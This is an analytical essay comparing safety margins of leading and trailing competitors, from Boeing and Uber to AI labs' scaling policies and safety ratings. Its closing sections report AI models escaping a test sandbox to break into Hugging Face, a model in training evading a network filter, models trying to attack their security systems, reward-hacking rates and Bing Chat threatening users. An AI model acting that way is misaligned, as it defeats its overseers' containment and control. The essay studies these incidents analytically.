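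Neither theory fits the disk-drive and patent data well. Keum reports that Lerner found disk-drive makers in the third quarter of the technological ranking as likely to increase their innovation as those in the bottom quarter. In Keum's own data, each further point of lost return had four to eight times as much effect among companies moderately below the median as among those in the bottom quarter. Very weak companies still responded, but a deeper shortfall added little to their response. The pattern remained when Keum left out the companies with the most debt, which is evidence against fear of bankruptcy as the explanation. Keum's explanation is that larger changes are disproportionately disruptive. Laying off 100 people, for example, is much more than ten times as disruptive as laying off 10.

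Laggards in this sample also hired and lost more inventors than other companies, which is evidence against rigidity. Under the stricter employment rule, they still raised their research spending, but it produced fewer patents. An outsider might have called these companies rigid when their managers were trying to change but couldn't replace enough staff.

Across the literature, organisations' average response to performance above or below a target is small. The meta-analysis *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback–Response Relationship* combines 263 results from 156 studies. Average effects for different settings and types of response ranged from −0.106 to 0.055, so some were negative and others positive. If these figures are correlations, as is usual in such research, the largest accounts for about 1% of the variation between organisations.

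An earlier version of the analysis found stronger evidence that disappointing results lead organisations to search for solutions than that they lead organisations to change. A company that is behind may commission research and consider new strategies without adopting any. *Self-assessment versus self-improvement motives*, a meta-analysis of 99 studies, proposes that organisations also choose which rivals to measure themselves against, and that this choice affects how they respond. Two AI companies with equally capable systems might react differently if one compared itself with the industry leader and the other with the average developer.

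### Companies compared with athletes and students

Companies differ most clearly from laboratory players in how hard they work when they are behind. Followers in Kassab and Xie's patent race put in less effort than leaders, while the lagging companies in Keum's study spent more on research. This may be because a laboratory player either reached the target first or lost, whereas a company that has had a bad year can recover over the next several years and earn a good profit without ever being first. The disk-drive makers far behind the leaders were more like hopeless followers in the laboratory, and many of them left the industry.

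The evidence is more consistent on how the size of the gap affects risk-taking. Like the weightlifters, Keum's companies didn't respond in proportion to how far behind they were, and those at the very bottom didn't stand out as last-place aversion would predict. However, companies at the bottom may drop out of the competition and the data, while athletes at the bottom stay in both, so the flatter response among the weakest companies could partly reflect which ones survived long enough to be counted.

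Unlike leading weightlifters, who were cautious, the biggest mainframe makers set themselves the hardest targets. Taking the lead doesn't give a lifter more resources, but a company with a large market share usually has more money and can survive an expensive failure. AI developers are more like the mainframe makers in this respect. If the leader has the most computing power, it may run the boldest projects simply because it has the resources, and a laggard's caution may reflect a smaller budget.

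Nearly all of these studies measured money, patents or products, so they can't show how much testing a company gave up. A company can do more research, or move into an unfamiliar field, and still keep a large safety margin. But a trailing company may be more tempted to cut safety if it has few other ways to catch up. In Keum's data, a legal rule that made it harder to replace staff stopped trailing companies from catching up through novel research. An AI developer that can't hire the people or buy the chips it needs may be in a similar position, but it could still shorten its tests.

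## Safety margins when firms and states fell behind

Accident investigators can find out how much testing an organisation gave up and who agreed to it, neither of which appears in patent records. The most useful cases here are those where people also knew at the time who was ahead.

### Boeing and the A320neo

In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul airliner with new engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Its American rival Boeing had no equivalent. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote from an estimated 600,000 pages of records, describes how Boeing responded.

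In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737. He thought Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, the existing 737 with new engines. An industry analyst estimated that the MAX would cost Boeing about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

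Falling behind pushed Boeing to drop an all-new aircraft, the higher-variance project, in favour of a design it had been building since the 1960s. The safety problem arose in that familiar design, so choosing the lower-variance project did not bring a larger safety margin.

The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones and were mounted differently, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on a reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. False readings set off MCAS repeatedly on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

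The committee documents several places where Boeing gave up some of its safety margin:

- In 2012 it cut 2,000 hours from the repeat testing of the aircraft's electronics, and considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours of simulator work.
- In 2013 managers rejected a backup indicator of airspeed because of its cost, and because it might have obliged airlines to train pilots in a simulator.
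- In June 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, since calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".
- In 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds without repeating its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

Boeing also did not share a warning about MCAS with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Some Boeing employees whose job was to represent the FAA inside the company knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

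The race's effect on the programme as a whole is well documented. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concludes that pressure to compete with the A320neo led to extensive efforts to cut costs and protect the schedule. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Individual decisions are harder to connect to Airbus, because the records the committee describes are about cost, certification and training. The reliance on one sensor looks partly like a blunder, since the chief project engineer said he hadn't known about it when he approved the more powerful MCAS.

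Boeing had similar trouble when it was ahead. Its long-haul 787 entered service in 2011, more than three years before the competing Airbus A350. Regulators grounded the 787 worldwide in January 2013 after two battery incidents, and investigators then found flawed safety assumptions and weak oversight, much as the committee later did with the MAX. Many employees blame a change in culture after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Boeing was also not short of money, since it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019.

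By 2018 the pressure had also shifted to filling existing orders, as the MAX was already Boeing's fastest-selling aircraft ever and the factory was rushing to keep up. That June, a factory supervisor raised safety concerns and told his general manager that the military would have halted production. Competition with Airbus explains well why Boeing hurried in 2011, but it explains less well why so little safety margin remained in 2018.

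### Uber behind Waymo

Uber set up its self-driving unit in 2015, six years after Google began the project that became Waymo. *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) describes leaked documents showing that in one week of March 2017, Uber's drivers had to take over from the software every 0.8 miles. A year later, Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach 13 miles between interventions, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2018). Waymo's cars in California managed 5,600 miles, and those of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, managed 1,250.

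These figures aren't strictly comparable. The companies drove on different roads, and one that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will look worse than one that tells them to wait. But these differences could hardly explain a gap of several hundredfold, and people in the industry already thought Uber was behind.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. By the time it predicted a collision, braking within its normal limits could no longer prevent one, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. The system relied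 on the human operator to intervene, but she was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

Uber had removed several layers of protection before that night. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, whose radar interfered with Uber's. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Managers only occasionally checked videos of their operators, even though those checks had caught 18 people breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

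In the autumn of 2017, Uber reduced the crew of each test car from two to one, the change that looks most like the choice of a company that was behind. The second person had sat beside the driver and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber told the NTSB that a simpler tablet now let one person do both jobs, and that the smaller crew allowed it to put more test cars on the road. With the same staff, it could run up to twice as many. The second person wasn't responsible for braking, but would probably have noticed if the driver was watching television.

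Morris (2018) reports in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that Uber made this change despite some employees' safety concerns. Uber planned to launch a driverless service in Arizona by December 2018. Five days before the crash, an employee had warned executives that several backup drivers didn't seem to have been properly vetted or trained (Fortune 2018).

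There is evidence that Uber's leaders thought they were in a race. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive until June 2017, thought Uber's survival depended on self-driving cars and was annoyed to be trailing Waymo, as Levine and Somerville reported from the trial in which Waymo accused Uber of stealing trade secrets. In February 2016 the engineer Anthony Levandowski, whose start-up Uber soon bought, texted Kalanick that they were in a race and that second place was the first loser, according to Quartz. He then suggested that they find "all the shortcuts" they could, a message CBS News also quotes.

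These messages are limited evidence that falling behind made Uber take more risks. They came up in a case about trade secrets, not testing, and both men had lost their jobs before Uber cut its crews. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the distracted operator and Uber's poor safety culture and did not mention rivals. Current and former employees told Business Insider that engineers had limited the car's ability to brake because of internal chaos and a wish to impress the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with a smooth demonstration ride. A smooth ride may have mattered more because Uber was so far behind, but managers at a leading company also try to impress their chief executive.

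Uber's next steps suggest how much time the safety margin would have taken. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, a long delay for a company that had hoped to carry passengers by the end of the year. In that time it changed the frequency of its radar so that the Volvo's safety systems could stay on, and it let its own software brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable. When it resumed testing, it drove at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

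### Cruise and the industry in 2026

Cruise's position was less clear. It was well behind Waymo in the 2018 figures, but in August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, and Cruise was announcing one new city after another. Cruise could claim to be level with Waymo, or even ahead, based on how quickly it was expanding.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also struck her. By Cruise's account, its software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The car then began pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. Pulling over is normally a precaution after a minor collision, so the immediate cause of the dragging was a perception error rather than a skipped safety step. The crash alone doesn't show whether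 Cruise had expanded before its software was ready.

The scandal that followed was mostly about disclosure. The law firm that Cruise had paid to investigate found no intentional deception (SiliconANGLE, *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident*, 2024). Staff had meant to show regulators a video of the dragging, but poor internet connections interrupted some of the showings and nobody mentioned the dragging itself. Welch's *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (2024) reports that GM blamed poor leadership and that the law firm described executives as adversarial towards regulators. None of these explanations depends on Cruise being behind Waymo. Luu, who published notes on the law firm's findings, thinks most journalists who covered them hadn't read them, which is a reason to be careful with confident retellings.

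Neither company is still in the race. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and now offers rides in Waymo's cars, while GM stopped paying for Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo, which entered 2026 as the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, has had safety problems too. In December 2025 it announced a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Tesla, a later entrant, was well behind when it launched its service in Austin in June 2025, but it began with an employee in the passenger seat of each car as a monitor.

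Waymo's caution may have been as much a result of its lead as a cause of it. Waymo started years before its more reckless rivals and had a very rich parent company, so it could be patient. Its lead over them is therefore not clear evidence that careful companies win.

### The race to the Moon

The Soviet Union and the United States both took serious risks with their astronauts in the 1960s, and the United States overtook the Soviet Union partway through the race. The Soviet Union put the first person in space in April 1961 and achieved most of the early firsts. By the end of 1966 the United States had flown ten two-man Gemini missions, while no cosmonaut had flown since March 1965.

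| Decision | Who seemed to be ahead | Link to the race |
|---|---|---|
| Flying three men in Voskhod 1, October 1964 | Soviet Union | Strong. Soviet leaders wanted to fly three people before the Americans flew two |
| The Apollo 1 ground test, January 1967 | United States, narrowly | Indirect, through the deadline that President Kennedy had set for a landing |
| Launching Soyuz 1 with a cosmonaut, April 1967 | United States, though a fire had just halted Apollo | Likely. Accounts describe political pressure, but some popular versions are unreliable |
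| Launching the N1 Moon rocket without a full ground test of its first stage, February 1969 | United States, clearly | Partial. The designers had chosen years earlier to save time and money |
| Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon, August to November 1968 | United States, narrowly | Documented, but NASA also had another reason |

Voskhod 1 may be the clearest case of a competitor trading safety for speed, and it happened while the Soviet Union was leading the space race. To fit three men into a capsule built for one, Soviet engineers removed the ejection seat and left the crew without spacesuits. If the rocket had failed early in the launch, the crew could not have escaped. The flight succeeded, so it seldom appears on lists of disasters.

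The Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, and the hatch opened inwards, so the crew couldn't open it once the fire raised the pressure inside. Managers hadn't classed the test as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel. They seem to have missed the danger rather than knowingly accepted it for the sake of speed, although they had little time in the schedule to reconsider.

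Three months later Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of Soyuz 1 failed. All three attempts to test the spacecraft without a crew had gone badly wrong, and the Soviet Union launched him anyway. This decision fits the picture of a reckless laggard better than any other in the table. The N1 rocket also fits, though it carried no crew. Engineers never fired the 30 engines of its first stage together on the ground, and all four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed.

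The decisions about flying around the Moon in late 1968 suggest the opposite. Because NASA's lunar lander was running late, George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending Apollo 8 into lunar orbit without one. American intelligence had also warned that cosmonauts might soon fly around the Moon, and participants later disagreed about which reason mattered more. The crew would be the first to ride the Saturn V rocket, which had engine failures in its most recent test, and they would have no lander to use as a lifeboat. As a safeguard, NASA waited for Apollo 7 to succeed in Earth orbit before giving final approval.

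The Soviet Union had a spacecraft that could have carried cosmonauts around the Moon first. In November 1968 an uncrewed test flight, Zond 6, lost cabin pressure and crashed on its return, and Soviet officials didn't risk a crew. So when the race was closest, the United States took the bolder option even though it was ahead, and the Soviet Union held back. The American choice fits Armstrong and colleagues' model of a leader with a close rival, but the Soviet caution fits it less well.

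### Evidence that doesn't start from a disaster

Statistical studies can include companies where nothing went wrong. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the finances of large American airlines with their safety records over about three decades. Less profitable airlines, especially the smaller ones, had higher rates of accidents and incidents. This may be because they saved on maintenance or training, or because they flew older aircraft on harder routes.

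Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, used injury records that American companies had filed with the federal safety regulator. Injury rates were higher at companies that had just met or narrowly beaten analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that had missed them or beaten them comfortably. The companies with higher injury rates had apparently given their employees more work and cut spending that managers could easily postpone. The effect was weaker where unions were stronger, and where a company's insurance premiums depended more on its injury claims.

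Madsen (2013), in *Perils and Profits*, found that airlines had more safety problems when their profits were close to their targets than when they were far below or far above them. This conflicts with the simple version of Rose's result and resembles the pattern among weightlifters who were just short of a medal. If that is right, the weakest company isn't necessarily the most dangerous.

Shortage of money is another mechanism, separate from falling behind, since a market leader can be short of cash and a laggard with a rich owner can have plenty. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rose with a company's debt and after its cash flow fell, and dropped after its cash flow improved.

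All four studies measure a company against its own finances or a forecast, not against a rival. They are good evidence that organisations protect people less well under financial pressure, but they apply to races only to the extent that falling behind creates that pressure. It did for Boeing when American Airlines called, but it may not for a well-funded laboratory that is six months behind.

### What a fair test would need

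People remember the 737 MAX, the Tempe crash and Soyuz 1 because of the deaths. An investigator who starts from a death will nearly always find a shortened test or an ignored warning, since most large projects have some of both. To learn whether trailing projects have more of them, we would also need to study trailing projects that cut corners without an accident, trailing projects that didn't cut corners, and leading projects of both kinds.

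Trailing projects can also have more accidents in total simply because there are more of them. Suppose an industry has 10 leading projects and 40 trailing ones, each with a 5% chance of a serious accident. On average, the leaders would have 0.5 accidents and the trailing projects would have 2. Someone who read only the accident reports would see four times as many accidents among trailing projects, even though being behind had no effect on risk.

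Regulation and liability also varied between these cases. The FAA let Boeing's own employees certify much of the MAX, and 39% of respondents to a 2016 company survey said they perceived undue pressure. California quickly stopped Uber's tests after its cars ran red lights in 2016, while Arizona did not intervene. Soviet officials could hide a failure that NASA would have had to explain on television. Because of such differences, a laggard under lenient rules will behave differently from a leader under strict ones, even if neither cares about the race.

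A fair test would therefore include every competitor in an industry under the same rules, and record who was ahead before anyone knew the outcome. It would measure the safety margin directly, in hours of testing, people per test car or waived requirements, because accidents are too rare and depend too much on luck to measure it well. It would also need competitors to fall behind for reasons unrelated to their safety choices, since skipping tests can put a company ahead.

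A rival's surprise launch comes close to meeting that last condition. For example, Boeing's records could show whether planned testing hours fell on its competing aircraft after Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010, compared with Boeing's other aircraft over the same years. We would learn much more from similar records at many companies, including those whose products never hurt anyone, than from another famous crash.

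## What AI developers have done when ahead and behind

If laggards in AI gamble with safety, we would expect developers that are further behind to keep a smaller safety margin for a given level of danger. The comparison has to hold danger equal because more dangerous models need more safety work. A company whose model can't plan a cyberattack adds almost no risk by skipping the tests for cyberattacks, while a company whose model can break into other firms' computers may need months of extra work to bring the risk down to the same level.

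### Who counts as the leader

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the top model changed 17 times and the median leader stayed in first place for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

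That count includes times when a company's new model took the lead from its own earlier one, as when OpenAI's o3-pro replaced its o3. Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the lead has passed from one company to another.

Some of these leads were too small to measure. On Epoch AI's index, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record of 144.6 on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 beat it with 147.1 on 16 April. The scores' 90% confidence intervals overlap (142.6 to 147.3 and 145.3 to 148.5), so we can't be sure which model was more capable. The size of a lead can also depend on the index. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index but was three points behind on one by the firm Artificial Analysis.

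Developing and testing a model takes months, so a company may also be behind when it decides how much to test and ahead when it releases the model. Comparing the few companies that repeatedly take the lead with the rest makes more sense than comparing whichever company is first this month with whichever is second.

### Policies that depend on rivals

Several developers have written down how a rival's behaviour would affect their own precautions. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the change as a rollback of its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them.

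Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| It is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant |
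| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

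A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research.

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors, A and B, are all about to build such a model. If A and B are both careful, Anthropic has promised to be at least as careful. If B is careless, neither promise to delay applies, even if A is careful. If B is so far behind that it won't have such a model soon, its carelessness no longer matters. So the commitments lapse when a careless rival is close, which is also when a leader cuts safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race.

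Anthropic can still pause when its policy doesn't require it to, and says it would strongly consider doing so. If it goes ahead largely because other developers' systems would be dangerous anyway, its board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the risk report, and Anthropic must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use a rival as an excuse, but they don't limit how much risk it can take.

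Anthropic argues for the change by saying that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, though it adds that this hasn't happened yet. Its concern is about falling behind in the future, which a leader can fear as much as a laggard. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to take costly measures or even pause once a model crossed a danger threshold, so it had an incentive not to declare that one had. The old promise was also weaker than many readers thought. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite and defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that earlier versions already let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones.

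Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would still have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

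This condition doesn't depend on OpenAI's own position in the race. Even if OpenAI were far ahead, a careless release by a developer far behind could lead it to lower its requirements, whereas under Anthropic's policy a developer that far behind doesn't count. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

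Google DeepMind kept the most discretion. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said that whether the company adopted the measures described might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The framework gave no test like OpenAI's for deciding when to depart from those measures.

These conditions show only what companies have reserved the right to do. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives some evidence of what they have done. It mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. GPT-4 was the last model to lead for a year, so the reviews got shorter as the race got closer. But OpenAI had also automated much of its testing, which can make tests faster without making them less thorough.

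### Safety ratings and capability

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, had seven experts grade nine AI companies on their safety practices for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The experts used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and graded on a scale from 0 to 4.3. One of them was Robert Trager, who co-wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

| Company | Safety score | Grade | Rough place in capability | Answered the institute's survey |
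|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Leading group | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Leading group | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Leading group | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Middle group | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Further back | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | Further back | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Middle group | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Further back | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Further back | No |

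The capability groups are deliberately coarse. Each of the first three companies has held first place on Epoch's index at some point since February 2024. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, so the three Chinese companies and France's Mistral have never led. Meta and xAI, also American, compete with the leading three but have usually been behind them.

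The pattern appears at first to support the claim about laggards. The average safety score is 2.32 in the leading group, 0.99 in the middle group and 0.64 in the trailing group. The three leading companies also take the top three places in safety, which would have a 1 in 84 chance of happening if safety were unrelated to capability.

The pattern is much weaker outside the leading group. xAI scores below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, although both are further behind in the race, and the middle group's average is higher than that of the companies behind it only because of Meta. The nine companies' scores are also not all independent evidence. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so the two companies share some habits. The three Chinese companies share a regulator, and the Future of Life Institute attributes their ratings largely to the Chinese regulatory environment.

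The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Answering earns credit on one of the 37 indicators and gives the reviewers more evidence. Part of the difference between Meta and xAI may therefore reflect how much each company told the reviewers.

The overall score covers governance and openness as well as the behaviour of models, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns against treating it as proof that a company's models are safe. Grades for current harms, which cover performance on safety tests and the handling of incidents, are less closely linked to capability. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each get a C− in this category, while Meta gets a D− and xAI gets an F.

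A company's safety practices also seem to change more slowly than its position in the race. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places in the same order in the previous edition. First place in capability changes every few weeks, so the differences in safety between these three can't be mainly a response to who is currently ahead. Governance grades would change slowly anyway, because companies don't rewrite their rules after each launch.

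Tests of the models themselves have had mixed results. In December 2026, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported results from the safety company Gray Swan, including a test of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reward hacked 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's best models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. But Google DeepMind is in the leading group, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash reward hacked 62.8% of the time.

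Google DeepMind did best at resisting prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. A company can therefore be among the best at preventing one kind of failure and among the worst at preventing another, so its rank depends on which failures the raters count. Gemini 3.8 Flash is also one of Google's lighter models, so comparing it with another company's flagship partly measures a difference between product tiers rather than between companies.

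### Microsoft and Bing Chat

Microsoft's launch of Bing Chat is the best-known case of a trailing company rushing out an AI product. On 7 February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, which handled only a few percent of the world's searches. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that the company had made Google dance.

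Within days the chatbot had threatened some users. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each and users to 50 questions a day, saying that very long conversations confused the model. Microsoft introduced the limit so quickly that it could probably have done so before the launch if more testing had revealed the problem.

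Microsoft had little to lose in search, since a chatbot that behaved strangely could hardly drive away many users, and a good one might win some from Google. It was less clearly behind in AI, because its partnership with OpenAI gave it access to the leader's technology that few trailing companies have. Microsoft was running Bing Chat on a version of GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI released that model to the public.

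Google also hurried, although it dominated search. It announced its chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's launch, and an early advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope. The two launches are better evidence that a narrowing gap makes everyone rush than that laggards are especially careless. The harm was mostly embarrassment, so we can't infer from them whether Microsoft would have taken the same chance with a model that could hurt people.

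### The Hugging Face attack

By 2026 some models could do much more harm than insulting a user. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of its computers. The models exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

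That same month, the Future of Life Institute published its index, in which OpenAI had the second-highest score overall and the highest for risk assessment. The company responsible for the year's most prominent failure was therefore among the most capable and, by this measure, among the most careful. A laggard with weaker models might not have been able to cause the attack, even if it had done no safety tests.

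It is harder to say whether competition played a part. The models escaped during a test, so OpenAI hadn't skipped testing, and it had reasons to switch off their safeguards, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. The mistake was to rely so heavily on the sandbox. A company in less of a hurry might have checked the sandbox more thoroughly first, but we would need OpenAI's internal records to know whether time pressure is why it didn't.

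OpenAI says its normal safeguards would have prevented the attack. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes later tests in which models faced very hard hacking tasks and could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and the newer Astra in none. The results are encouraging for Astra, but they come from OpenAI's own simulations, and another OpenAI model escaped three weeks later.

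On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got around a network filter and asked an outside chatbot a question while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The automatic stop, which was part of OpenAI's safety margin, then failed, and the training run continued for about two and a half hours.

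### Who slowed down in 2026

OpenAI held back some of its own work several times after the July attack.

| What OpenAI held back | Reason it gave | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Some training of its most advanced models, including Astra | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success | New security requirements for training | Longer than two weeks, until 28 August |
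| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | The escape of 20 September | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time needed to meet its safety standards | Not announced |

OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, and Axios suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. OpenAI did so with rivals close behind and without waiting for them to agree to do the same. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had observed that every developer's call for a pause depended on competitors in several countries stopping at the same time. OpenAI therefore acted more cautiously than its public position required, at least for a few weeks.

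The two general pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half as long as the median model stays in first place. OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much ground because of them, since GPT-6.2 Astra tied with Anthropic's best model on Epoch's index in November. It might have been ahead without the pauses. But a developer that can stop for a few weeks and stay level has much less reason to cut corners than developers do in theoretical models of very close races.

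The pauses also set OpenAI back by more than the days of training it lost. When it resumed training in October, it did not give its models live internet access, and it used other models to attack its defences. Those models found weaknesses in almost every service that still linked the training systems to the outside world. According to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several more. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

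In August, Anthropic argued that it didn't need a similar pause because its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But at the end of that month, it said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its models, like OpenAI's, had attacked outside systems.

Both companies also limited who could use some models at first, though not always by choice. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the US government asked OpenAI to restrict early access to GPT-5.6 so that officials could assess the model, and had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such delays are evidence of the government's caution rather than the companies' own.

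There is less to compare for the other developers. Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause, but that doesn't commit the company to anything until others agree. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. If that was the real reason, the delay is a counterexample to the claim, because Meta was trying to catch up.

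xAI fits the claim better. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. The institute also reports that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no safety framework. Without a published threshold for pausing, outsiders can't tell whether a company has ignored one. A list of announced pauses will therefore favour companies that have said in advance what would make them stop.

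### Why leaders might look safer or more dangerous

A leader reaches dangerous capabilities first, so being ahead can appear to be the reason it pauses. Suppose two companies both pause training whenever a model escapes its sandbox in more than 1% of tests. The leader's model exceeds that rate in August, and the laggard's, four months behind, exceeds it in December. An observer in September would think the leader was cautious and the laggard reckless, even though their policies were identical.

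Counts of disclosed incidents can mislead in the other direction by making careful companies look dangerous. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to UA.News, and it could do so only because it had looked for that activity. A company that doesn't monitor its agents would have nothing to report. Ratings that reward disclosure, by contrast, make careful companies look safe.

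The strongest models also get the most attention from governments, journalists and outside testers, and the leading companies know that a failure will become public. A difference in safety margins between leading and trailing companies may therefore come from this scrutiny rather than from their positions in the race.

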